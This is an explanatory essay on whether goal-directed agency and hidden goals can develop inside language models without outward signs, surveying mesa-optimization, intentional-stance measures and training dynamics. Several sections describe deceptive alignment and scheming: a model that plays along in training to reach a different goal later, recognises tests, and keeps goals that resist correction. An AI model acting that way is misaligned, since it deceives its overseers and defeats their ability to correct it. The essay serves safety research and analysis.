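# Whether goal-directed agency can develop inside an AI model without external signs

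## What would count as agency inside a model, and as an external sign of it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic training process sets. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Their developers choose the training text and the training method, but nobody specifies how the finished model should arrive at an answer, and nobody can tell what its numbers do together just by reading them. So it seems possible that a model could come to hold goals and plan towards them while its text and actions look just like those of a model with no goals. AI safety researchers care about this possibility because much of the testing of new models consists of watching what they write and do.

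In this debate, agency, or goal-directedness, means having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences, and acting to bring about the preferred states. Marks, Lindsey and Olah use a similar definition in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), an Anthropic essay, but warn that no definition is well established. An external sign of agency is anything an observer can get without examining the model's internals: its text, its actions, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the probabilities it gives to possible next words.

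### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *gpt oss* describes a family of openly available models with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, thousands of times for a long answer.

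A model's weights are numbers that stay fixed once training ends and are the same for every user and question. Its activations are the numbers it computes with those weights while processing a particular input. If a model makes a plan, the plan exists in the activations while the model is working on that input, and the ability to make plans is in the weights.

At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the residual stream as a shared memory. At the first layer, it holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, one fixed multiplication turns it into scores for the next token. Any planning that never appears in the model's output has to happen between these two points.

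Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* shrinks. Gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly that way, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so two models that give the same outputs on the training data get the same loss, even if their internal computations differ.

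A network with only this training in prediction is a base model. Marks and colleagues point out that to continue the worked solution of a multiplication, a network needs the method of multiplication, and that to continue a story about two rivals for a job, it needs some model of what each of them wants. In post-training, developers then adjust the weights further so that the assistant's replies in a dialogue become the helpful and careful ones they prefer.

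### Two definitions

One way to define agency is by a system's internal workings. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective which the system itself represents. Whether a system is an optimizer is then "a property of its internal structure" and does not depend on its results. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well but is not an optimizer because it runs no search. The cap resulted from a person's search through possible designs.

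Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If the network it produces also runs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below". The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The mesa-objective is whatever the network's search uses to score options. The behavioural objective is what an observer would infer from the network's behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap, which runs no search, has a behavioural objective in the trivial sense that it behaves like a bottle cap.

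This definition is clear but may be too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives.

The other definition is based on prediction. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a strategy he calls the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants based on its beliefs. If this strategy reliably predicts much of a system's behaviour, then for Dennett the system really does have beliefs and desires, and nothing more is required.

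Dennett raises the obvious objection that this test seems to count too many things as agents. The lectern in his lecture room could be described as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and this description would predict its behaviour perfectly. He rules the lectern out because the description gives the audience no prediction they did not already have. A thermostat barely qualifies, and he sees only differences of degree, though very large ones, between thermostats and people.

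The stance is hard to apply to language models, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains. An observer can more or less take an animal's drives (food, safety, mating) for granted and work out its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, beliefs and desires are both in doubt, so a given behaviour fits many combinations of them.

### Two route-finders

Suppose two programs each take in a square grid with a start, a goal and some cells that are walls, and return the shortest route as a list of moves.

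One program searches by marking every open cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal, and then it traces the route back. The other program holds a table of answers, which its author made by running the searching program on every grid up to four cells by four. A four-by-four grid has 16 places for the start and 15 for the goal, and each of the other 14 cells may be open or wall, so the table needs 16 × 15 × 2¹⁴ = 3,932,160 entries for that size, which any laptop could hold.

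The two programs give identical answers on all of these grids, so someone who tests only small grids will never tell them apart. Hubinger's definition distinguishes them because one explores routes and the other looks them up. The intentional stance treats them alike, because "it wants to reach the goal by the shortest way" predicts both without error.

The searching program can also solve a five-by-five grid. The table has no entry for that grid, so the other program returns an error or, if it has a fallback rule, the answer for a similar stored grid, which may lead into a wall. The stance then no longer works for the table program. The two definitions disagreed only because the tests covered so few cases.

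Tables also quickly become too large. At five by five the count passes five billion, and at seven by seven it is around 3 × 10¹⁷. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues more generally that stored answers are practical only in fairly simple environments, and that a table can do no better than naive interpolation on unfamiliar inputs. Dennett makes a similar point about brains, which have to deal with far more situations than they could list and so presumably rely on compact, general principles. But he distinguishes the claim that a creature's behaviour shows a pattern of beliefs and desires from the claim that a matching pattern exists inside its head, and he thinks the reasons for believing the second claim are good but not overwhelming.

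A trained network need not resemble either program. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave almost exactly this task to GPT-OSS-20B, one of the OpenAI models mentioned above. They used text drawings of grids from seven to fifteen cells across, ran the model 3,000 times in the basic version, and compared each move with what an optimal search would do. The drawings showed the whole grid, and the model wrote out some reasoning before it moved, so part of its planning was visible in its output.

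A stored table cannot explain these results. The largest grids allow more than 10⁵⁰ arrangements, and rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference to performance. But the model did not search perfectly, and its moves got worse as the grids grew larger and more crowded with walls. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. One could explain this by saying that the model wants keys, or by saying that in most text about grids with keys, somebody picks up the key.

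Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the model's activations and recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. They conclude that neither behavioural tests nor internal inspection is enough alone. Their results also suggest that "search or no search" is too coarse a distinction for real networks, which may combine an imprecise map, some lookahead and several rules of thumb.

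### Three things "no external signs" can mean

Someone who claims that agency could develop in a model without external signs may mean that no sign has appeared *so far*, on the inputs people have examined. This is true of the searching route-finder until someone tests it on a bigger grid. Hubinger and colleagues describe another case, in which it is unclear which goal an agent has. The agent trains on mazes where every door is red, and it is rewarded for reaching a door. Heading for doors and heading for red things therefore earn the same reward. Only a maze with blue doors and a few red objects would show which goal the agent had learned.

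A much stronger claim is that no sign would appear on *any possible* input. In a famous example from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies are sensible whatever the judge tries. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belongs to the people who wrote the conversations. He concludes that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one of them thinks. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

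The stronger claim, that a model could have agency that produces no external sign on any input, is hard to test because no set of tests covers every input. External signs include actions by definition, so this kind of agency would never affect what the model does. It might interest philosophers of mind, but it would not be a safety concern.

External signs of agency may also be present but go unnoticed. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, with heads meaning a harmless probability puzzle and tails meaning a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, the post-trained model favoured its preferred outcome, while the base model typically put the chances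 near even. A single "heads" would not have seemed unusual to a reader, but the experimenters could detect the preference from the output probabilities alone. Signs missed in this way can be found by measuring outputs better.

The question is empirical if "without external signs" means that no signs have appeared so far. A researcher can examine the internals of a model whose behaviour looks unremarkable, find what seems to be a search process or a represented goal, and use it to predict what the model will do on an untried input. Running the model on that input may then show that the prediction was wrong. Experiments can also investigate signs that observers missed, but they mainly test the observers' methods.

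### Unused, in use, or concealed

People also slide between three quite different conditions of the machinery itself.

A model can contain planning machinery that it doesn't use. Marks and colleagues mention that many developers think post-training mostly draws out abilities a base model already has. A base model may be able to write excellent code but often fail to, because excellent code is not always the most likely continuation. Block distinguishes a disposition, which is what a system would do given certain inputs, from a capacity, which is what it would do given those inputs and the right internal conditions. Unused planning machinery is a capacity in this sense. It is stored in the weights, but activations recorded on ordinary inputs may show no trace of it.

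A model can also use internal machinery without mentioning it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model printed the numbers. The researchers examined its activations during the task with a tool that lists the words an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. Those words included "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the request nor the answer. The model was tracking its progress, which the task didn't require it to print.

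Concealing a goal requires much more. The goal must be active in the model, and the model must also shape its output so that an observer will not detect it. To do that, the model needs some representation of the observer, or of training, and of what would happen if the goal were discovered. Block recalls the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "super-super-spartans", a community of perfect actors who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. The AI counterpart is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one.

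A model that plans ahead internally is not necessarily hiding anything. Most of what happens inside any network never appears in its output, because the computation is vast and the output is a short string of tokens.

### Whether there is a fact to find

All of this assumes that goal-directedness is an objective property of a system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) reject that assumption in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, arguing that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well some formal model of agents fits the system. Their argument applies both to studying a model's behaviour and to examining its internals.

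A mouse that heads for cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. It may or may not still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be turned into another goal by adding a condition, and it is very hard to say in general which of the two the mouse has. The maze with blue doors would show whether the agent was after doors or red things, but not whether it was after doors or, for example, exits.

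In their view, looking inside a system does not remove the problem. Different systems, and even a single system, can pursue the same goal through quite different mechanisms, so a detector built around one mechanism may miss the others. This is plausible, since a route-finder can search forwards from the start or backwards from the goal, and its internal state would look different in each case. The goal also need not be wholly inside the system. A mouse that only keeps track of something yellow may still be searching for cheese. Similarly, Dennett's thermostat would regulate the water level if it were wired to a water tank instead of a boiler, with no change to its insides.

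Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The result does not support so strong a conclusion. Many different settings of the weights can perform the same task, so raw weights are about the hardest place to look for a goal, and the classifier was given no data from networks processing inputs. Arghal and colleagues used activations instead and recovered the goal's approximate location, though only in one model and on one kind of task.

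The philosophical part of the case is stronger, but Dennett had an answer to much of it decades earlier. He imagines Martians who know physics so well that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords without ever treating him as an agent. They would still miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Anyone may choose whether to take the intentional stance, he writes, but the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". If so, a good fit between a model of agents and a system is evidence about the system too.

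Rajcic and Søgaard can reply that several interpretations may fit equally well. Dennett grants that this can happen but considers it negligible in practice for humans, whose lives are so intricate that rival interpretations soon fail. The problem is harder to dismiss for language models, because both their beliefs and their goals are uncertain.

If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, researchers can't expect a yes-or-no answer when they ask whether a model *has* a certain goal, as they could if they asked whether a patient has a certain virus. Rajcic and Søgaard still accept measures of goals as tools, provided that the assumptions are stated openly, but they would prefer to run agents in realistic simulations and watch how persistent behaviour arises. Researchers can also still ask many questions about mechanism, because these don't need the word "goal". For example, they can ask whether the network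 computes something about a later output before it gets there, whether altering that part of the computation changes the later output, and whether the system finds another way to the same end when its usual route is blocked. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes tests of this kind, which intervene on a system to separate the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. Whether the searching route-finder "really" wants to reach the goal square may well depend on how one likes to describe things, but under any description it can cross a five-by-five grid and the table cannot.

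## Why agency might form gradually during training, and why it might not

A programmer wrote the search into the searching route-finder, but nobody writes one into a language model, so if a model plans towards goals of its own, training must have produced both the planning and the goals. Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how this could happen, and much of the later debate starts from their paper. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents much the same case and applies it to any flexible model that learns by gradient descent, including one that only predicts the next word.

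### When searching beats remembering

A network can do some tasks without learning to search. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network can learn those rules instead. Chess and Go have far too many positions for this approach, and the best programs for them in 2019 ran a search that their programmers had built in. Hubinger and colleagues think that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn one to play chess well.

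They support this with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend, and the network will face *N* different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting. Training can spend its bits on tuning the network's responses directly, but then it has to divide them among all *N* situations. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search that supplies *x* bits in whichever situation comes up. Each situation then gets a total of

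(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and the model assumes that training finds the *x* that makes this total largest.

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and each bit of search takes 50 bits to build, so that training can produce at most 20 bits of search. Those 20 bits are available in every situation, however many there are. Direct tuning has to divide the 1,000 bits among the situations, so it supplies 100 bits to each of 10 situations but only one bit to each of 1,000. The two methods are equal at 50 situations. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable simplifications. One of them probably exaggerates the case for search, because real situations have a lot in common and a rule of thumb from one often works in another.

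*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step tasks must have learned a model that predicts how its environment behaves. An observer who knows the agent's goals can recover that model from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that involve chance and that the agent sees only in part. A predictive model is a large part of what an agent needs to plan. But the theorem assumes an agent that can already accomplish the goals people give it, and doesn't establish whether it has any goals of its own.

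Training also tends to favour simple networks, and a program that searches for answers can be simpler than a long list of them. Directions through a maze with 10,000 forks take 10,000 bits to write down, one for each left or right turn, while a program that solves any maze may be shorter. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the pressure towards simplicity is strong enough, training on one long maze could produce a network that can solve any maze. Training on human text may also encourage planning, because people plan and predicting what they will write may require something similar. A network could then use the same machinery for other purposes.

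Search is also more likely to develop in a larger network, which can represent more complex algorithms, and in one that can store intermediate results, which lets a search run longer. A penalty on computing time discourages search, since looking up an answer is usually faster. A language model's fixed number of layers limits how long a search can run within one token, but a model that writes out its reasoning can keep intermediate results in the text. Planning that relies on the text is at least partly visible.

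### How the learned objective can differ from the training objective

Training scores only outputs, so a network that searches with the wrong objective is not penalized as long as that objective leads to the right actions on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns reward when a lamp lights up. Pressing a button turns on the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can. The timing of the reward in the training data shows that it comes from the lamp, but the two agents behave identically and get the same score, so training does not favor the one that wants light.

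Training may even favour the wrong objective because it takes less reasoning to pursue. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Caring about pain directly makes this reasoning unnecessary. Such a substitute goal may also need fewer working parts than the real one, in which case a process of small improvements would probably build the substitute first.

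All this assumes that an internal objective steers what a system does. Belrose and Pope dispute this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. This is a search with an explicit objective, but they think that with more proposals the planner would find plans that fool the classifier rather than blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery. For example, it might have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The thought experiment is a good warning against treating every search as a capable agent. It doesn't rule out that a trained network could be a capable agent, since this planner can only choose among the plans the language model proposes.

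### What good training performance leaves open

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a score, as selection among patterns of computation inside the model. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. A coding model could earn the maximum score with very different motives. It might want reward itself, it might want something far in the future and score well so that its developers will deploy it, or it might have a patchwork of drives, such as passing tests and saying what the grader likes. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, points out that these models would behave alike in training and could act very differently afterwards.

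Hubinger and colleagues give a small example of the far-sighted motive. An agent runs five times on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. The first two runs are training, and if it visits B in either of them, an update to its weights makes it want A from then on. An agent that goes to B in the first run therefore gets there only once, while one that goes to A in both training runs can reach B in the other three. An agent that knows all this will do what its trainers want until training ends.

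This kind of deceptive alignment requires the agent to care about what happens after its weights change, to know roughly what training rewards, and to expect the threat of modification to end. If it can't tell which run it is in, its best plan is to go to B at random some of the time, which could expose the deception during training.

### Building a planner in small steps

Gradient descent can't produce a complete planner in one step, because each step is small and chosen to lower the loss immediately. Hubinger and colleagues call an algorithm reachable if a path of mostly improving steps leads to it, but they concede that a search algorithm may not help until much of it is in place.

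One argument that agency could form gradually is that the parts of a planner are useful separately. A model can predict text better if it knows what tends to follow what, can estimate whether a chess game or an argument is going well, or can compare two ways a sentence might end. A network could learn all of these abilities for unrelated reasons, and a small further change might connect them into a planner. Parts that don't help yet could also persist if they do almost no harm.

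It is hard to judge by intuition whether agency can form through a series of small improvements. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour to gain power, recalls the mistaken belief that eyes could not evolve this way. But he also mentions wheels, which evolution seems to have had trouble producing. A network has a vast number of weights that can all change at once, and this may open up paths that nobody would think of.

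Training can also push against general search. If the same calculation keeps coming up, training can replace it with a stored answer, which is quicker. A network would keep a general search only where situations vary too much for stored answers. Carlsmith also doubts that goals must begin as neat objectives. A model might start with a mix of impulses and rules of thumb, and only later come to pursue something in particular. In that case, there may be no single training step at which the model became an agent.

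### A hidden threshold

Gradual change inside a model can look sudden from outside. Suppose a model chooses between two actions by scoring each. The usual action's score stays at 2.0 throughout training while the other action's score, *r*, rises. Under the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities, the model chooses the other action with probability e^*r* / (e^*r* + e²).

| Stage of training | Score of usual action | Score of rival | Probability of rival | Top choice |
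|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 12% | Usual action |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 18% | Usual action |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% | Usual action |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% | Usual action |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 62% | Rival |

If the software always takes the action with the higher score, a tester who watches only the actions sees no change for four stages and then a complete reversal. But the rival action's probability had more than tripled by the fourth stage. Output probabilities are an external sign, so anyone reading them could have noticed the shift before the actions changed.

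If the software instead picks an action at random according to the probabilities, the rival appears in about one in eight tries from the start. Rarer behaviours are harder to catch by sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a behaviour's probability is far below 1/*n*, a sample of *n* outputs will almost always contain no example of it. The sample can't distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly overcame this limit. They measured how likely individual queries were to produce a behaviour such as a power-seeking action, and used the highest probabilities to forecast what would appear across up to a thousand times as many queries.

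Similar threshold effects have misled researchers about sudden new abilities. A pass-or-fail test can make steady improvement look like a jump, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using continuous scores and looking for internal measures that change first. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replotted earlier results with continuous scores and found mostly smooth curves. But thresholds don't explain every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks that differed only in their random starting conditions still fell into separate clusters on a continuous measure.

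The example in the table shows how a change can remain hidden, but the change need not involve agency, since a simple habit could grow stronger in the same way.

### Two origins for long-range goals

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with models that perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls schemers. He estimates a chance of about 25% that a model would be a schemer if it were coherently goal-directed, aware of its own situation and somewhat better than humans, and if developers had trained it with the standard methods of 2023 on long, varied, real-world tasks. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, which is the period over which training rewards or penalizes the model for the consequences of its actions. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a model could get such a goal.

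A long-term goal may arise independently of its usefulness for scheming. A model that practises collecting gold coins might come to want coins over all time, not just in the current episode. While it doesn't know that other episodes exist, both goals lead to the same behaviour. Later it learns how training works and realises that it will get more coins in the long run by doing what training rewards for now. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously mainly because goals don't come with time limits by default. However, nothing in training directly encourages the longer-term goal, and training will sometimes punish it. For example, a model with five minutes to solve a maths problem will score poorly if it spends them writing a letter urging the world to solve it within the century.

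A long-term goal may instead arise because it makes the model perform better in training. A model might already understand training but mainly want to satisfy its curiosity in the current episode, which lowers its reward. If its curiosity extended far enough into the future, it would have a reason to perform well in training, so gradient descent might make its goal more long-term. Carlsmith finds it hard to see how this could happen in small steps, because slightly more far-sighted curiosity might not yet give the model that reason. He compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment to the man's synapses would make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, but he finds it easier to imagine that one long-term drive among many already causes a little scheming, and that training strengthens this drive because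 doing so raises the reward.

Developers can do more about a long-term goal if it forms before the model understands training. If a model comes to want coins for all time, for example, they can offer it a choice between coins now and more coins later, and train it to take the coins now. They can't do this if the goal forms because the model already understands training. Anyone watching the scores would then see only that the model was getting better at its job as the goal formed. The fact that few goals lead to scheming would also be less reassuring, because training would be pushing the model towards those goals.

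### Whether training would remove a hidden goal

Sceptics argue that training should remove a hidden goal whether or not it changes the model's outputs. If the goal makes the outputs worse, the loss rises and gradient descent weakens whatever caused the change. This probably happens to most stray tendencies.

Training can penalise a goal only on inputs where it makes the outputs worse. Developers can look for more of these inputs, but there may be a great many wrong goals to expose. Hubinger and colleagues suggest measuring how hard a goal is for training to reach by the length of its description in bits. There are about a billion possible descriptions shorter than 30 bits, and each extra bit doubles that number. One well-chosen test can eliminate many wrong goals at once, so they call the task very difficult but not impossible.

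Tests like these also become unreliable once a model understands them. An agent can behave as a non-agent would, and a model that has the goal of collecting coins indefinitely can turn down an offer of more coins later if it recognises the offer as a test. So training on behaviour can't rule out agency. It can still make concealment difficult, because the agent has to recognise every test and training corrects it whenever it slips.

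If the goal never affects the outputs, the machinery behind it makes no difference to the loss, so gradient descent exerts no pressure to build or maintain it. Updates that improve other behavior will gradually disrupt any weights it shares with the rest of the network. Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. At a rate of one part in 100,000 per step, a weight that training does not otherwise maintain falls to 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps and to 5% after 300,000.

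This is a strong objection to a goal that has no effect on behavior, but a schemer's goal does affect its behavior. The agent on the grid goes to A because it wants B, so removing that desire would hurt its performance unless something else led it to A. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that such a goal could "crystallize", since it no longer affects the outputs in a way that training would correct. Machinery for deception might also survive because the model needs it for other tasks, such as predicting what a dishonest character will say.

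Carlsmith is less sure that the goal would stay the same. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at stacking. The altruist might well end up loving bricks. Carlsmith also reports Katja Grace's objection that nothing in training stops one goal from drifting into another, since a model that plays along because it wants to make paperclips someday would play along just as well if it wanted to make staples. Such drift is more likely to change the model's particular goal than to stop it from scheming.

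Scheming may also disappear because it takes extra reasoning. A model that simply wants reward doesn't have to reason about the distant future or look out for a chance to rebel, so training may favour it over a schemer. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage schemers have from being free to hold simpler goals. Hubinger and colleagues had noted the extra reasoning in 2019, but thought it could be small compared with the reasoning a hard task requires.

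Another objection is that predicting text teaches a model a great deal about instructions, honesty and harm before post-training gives it much incentive to pursue goals. If the model already understands the intended goal when it starts to become goal-directed, adopting that goal may be easier than developing a rival one. Next-word prediction also does little to encourage long-range goals. The training text is fixed, so a model's guess about one word doesn't affect the words that follow, and the model can never gain by guessing badly now to get an easier word later. It can still benefit from working out something early that will help it predict later words, but this is a very limited form of planning.

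This is a good reason to doubt that scheming is the default. Still, a model can understand what its developers want without wanting it, and a schemer needs that understanding too. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a model might learn what the intended goal is faster than gradient descent could change the goal it already has. The intended goal may not even score best. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that if some of a coding task's tests contain errors, a model that also passes the faulty tests will score higher than one that only writes correct code. Text that teaches a model about honesty also teaches it about AI training, so the model may learn how to play along soon after it learns what developers want.

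### Arguments from ignorance

Some people argue that a model that behaves well in training is probably scheming, because a huge variety of long-term goals would lead to that behavior and few harmless goals would. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would also prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, and in one experiment a network trained on 992 of them. Nearly all the possible functions that fit those 992 sums give wrong answers elsewhere, yet networks do learn to answer problems they haven't seen. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training reliably avoided these networks, even though their weights were often close to those of the networks it finds.

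The comparison refutes the simple version of the counting argument, but it is much weaker evidence that hidden goals don't form. A network that has memorised its sums can be detected because it fails on new ones, whereas a schemer would also do well on new problems of the kind it trained on.

Another post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. In that puzzle, someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is picked. It is one third if they pick the line's two ends at random, one half if they pick a point along a radius, and one quarter if they pick the line's midpoint. Likewise, nobody can say what share of possible AIs have hidden goals without saying how training picks among them. The post concludes that ignorance about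 how training picks doesn't justify confidence in either direction.

People who worry about hidden agency sometimes claim only that behaviour can't rule out an agent that acts like a non-agent, and that they have seen no convincing argument that anything else in training does. This is a reason to look inside models, but it doesn't make an agent likely. Behaviour also can't rule out countless other things a network might contain, most of which nobody expects to find.

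## What behaviour alone can establish

Dennett's intentional stance is a way of inferring what a system wants from what it does. Researchers have turned it into formulas and theorems, which they can use to say fairly precisely what an observer can learn about a system's goals from its behaviour and what the observer has to assume first.

### Scoring a guess about a goal

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a guess by how much better it predicts a system's choices than chance does. They write the guessed goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system would prefer. Real agents make mistakes, so the method doesn't assume that the system always takes the best option. It assumes that the system takes each option with a probability proportional to e^(*βu*), where *u* is the option's expected utility and *β*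 measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. At *β* = 0 the system chooses at random, and at a very high *β* it almost always takes the best option. For a choice among *k* options, the score is

max over *β* of the average of [ ln *p*(choice) − ln(1/*k*) ],

where *p*(choice) is the probability that this model of the system gave to the option it really took. For a series of choices, *u* also counts what each option leads to later, and the formula adds up the terms for all the choices.

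Their example is a mouse in the middle of a simple maze, with cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best *β* is ln 2, because e^*β* / (e^*β* + e^−*β*) = 2 / 2.5 = 0.8. The average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0.

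The score measures how much evidence the choices provide. The 80% mouse's score totals about 1.9 over ten choices, so the cheese hypothesis typically makes its movements about seven times as probable as random movement does. For the mouse that never errs, the factor after ten choices is 1,024. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative *β* predicts its movements perfectly. Its behaviour isn't random either, though one could give such a score a minus sign.

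Rajcic and Søgaard look for counterexamples to the measure by altering the maze. If the maze contains no cheese, no movement is better than any other for getting cheese, so a mouse that is desperate for cheese looks the same as one that is wandering about. A stone that craved cheese would behave like any other stone. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, the mouse's movements can't show whether it wanted to be swallowed.

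MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero on their measure for a goal that its choices can't affect. They warn against taking a zero to mean that the goal is absent. A model with a hidden goal may well be tested in a situation where nothing it can do would advance that goal. Its behaviour in the test would then contain no evidence of the goal.

Adding a second mouse creates a different difficulty, because each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do. A mouse that turns away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Methods for such cases exist, but the observer has to assume how the mice compete or cooperate. Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Language models regularly interact with people and other programs, so the case with two mice resembles their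 situation more closely.

The score also depends on what the observer thinks to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes is of little use. If the model pursues a goal that nobody has thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

The measure can also pick out the wrong goal. MacDermott and colleagues took a small grid with a goal region of one to four squares and scored the best policy for moving through it. As the region grew, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies would have reached it by chance. When an algorithm searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The best policy went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like the behaviour of an agent aiming only for those squares.

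According to one theorem on goal-directedness, a system that can influence next week only through tomorrow must be at least as goal-directed towards something about tomorrow as towards anything about next week. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait until next week to see that the system is pursuing something. But the goal for tomorrow may look harmless. Carlsmith's schemers would seem strongly directed towards doing well in training, and so would a model with no further aims.

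### Separating effort from ability

A system that falls short of a goal may not be trying, or it may not be able to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, distinguish these cases by comparing a model's results with what its own abilities would allow:

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

*R* is the model's average result on a task, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R*\* is the best result possible with the model's abilities. A score of 1 means the model used its abilities fully, even if the result was poor, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

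In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with a random error of about 10% each time. Two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average. If the model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but builds a 16.5 cm tower, it has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over that average, so it scores 0.75. The researchers tested how well the model can measure by separately asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured that well throughout.

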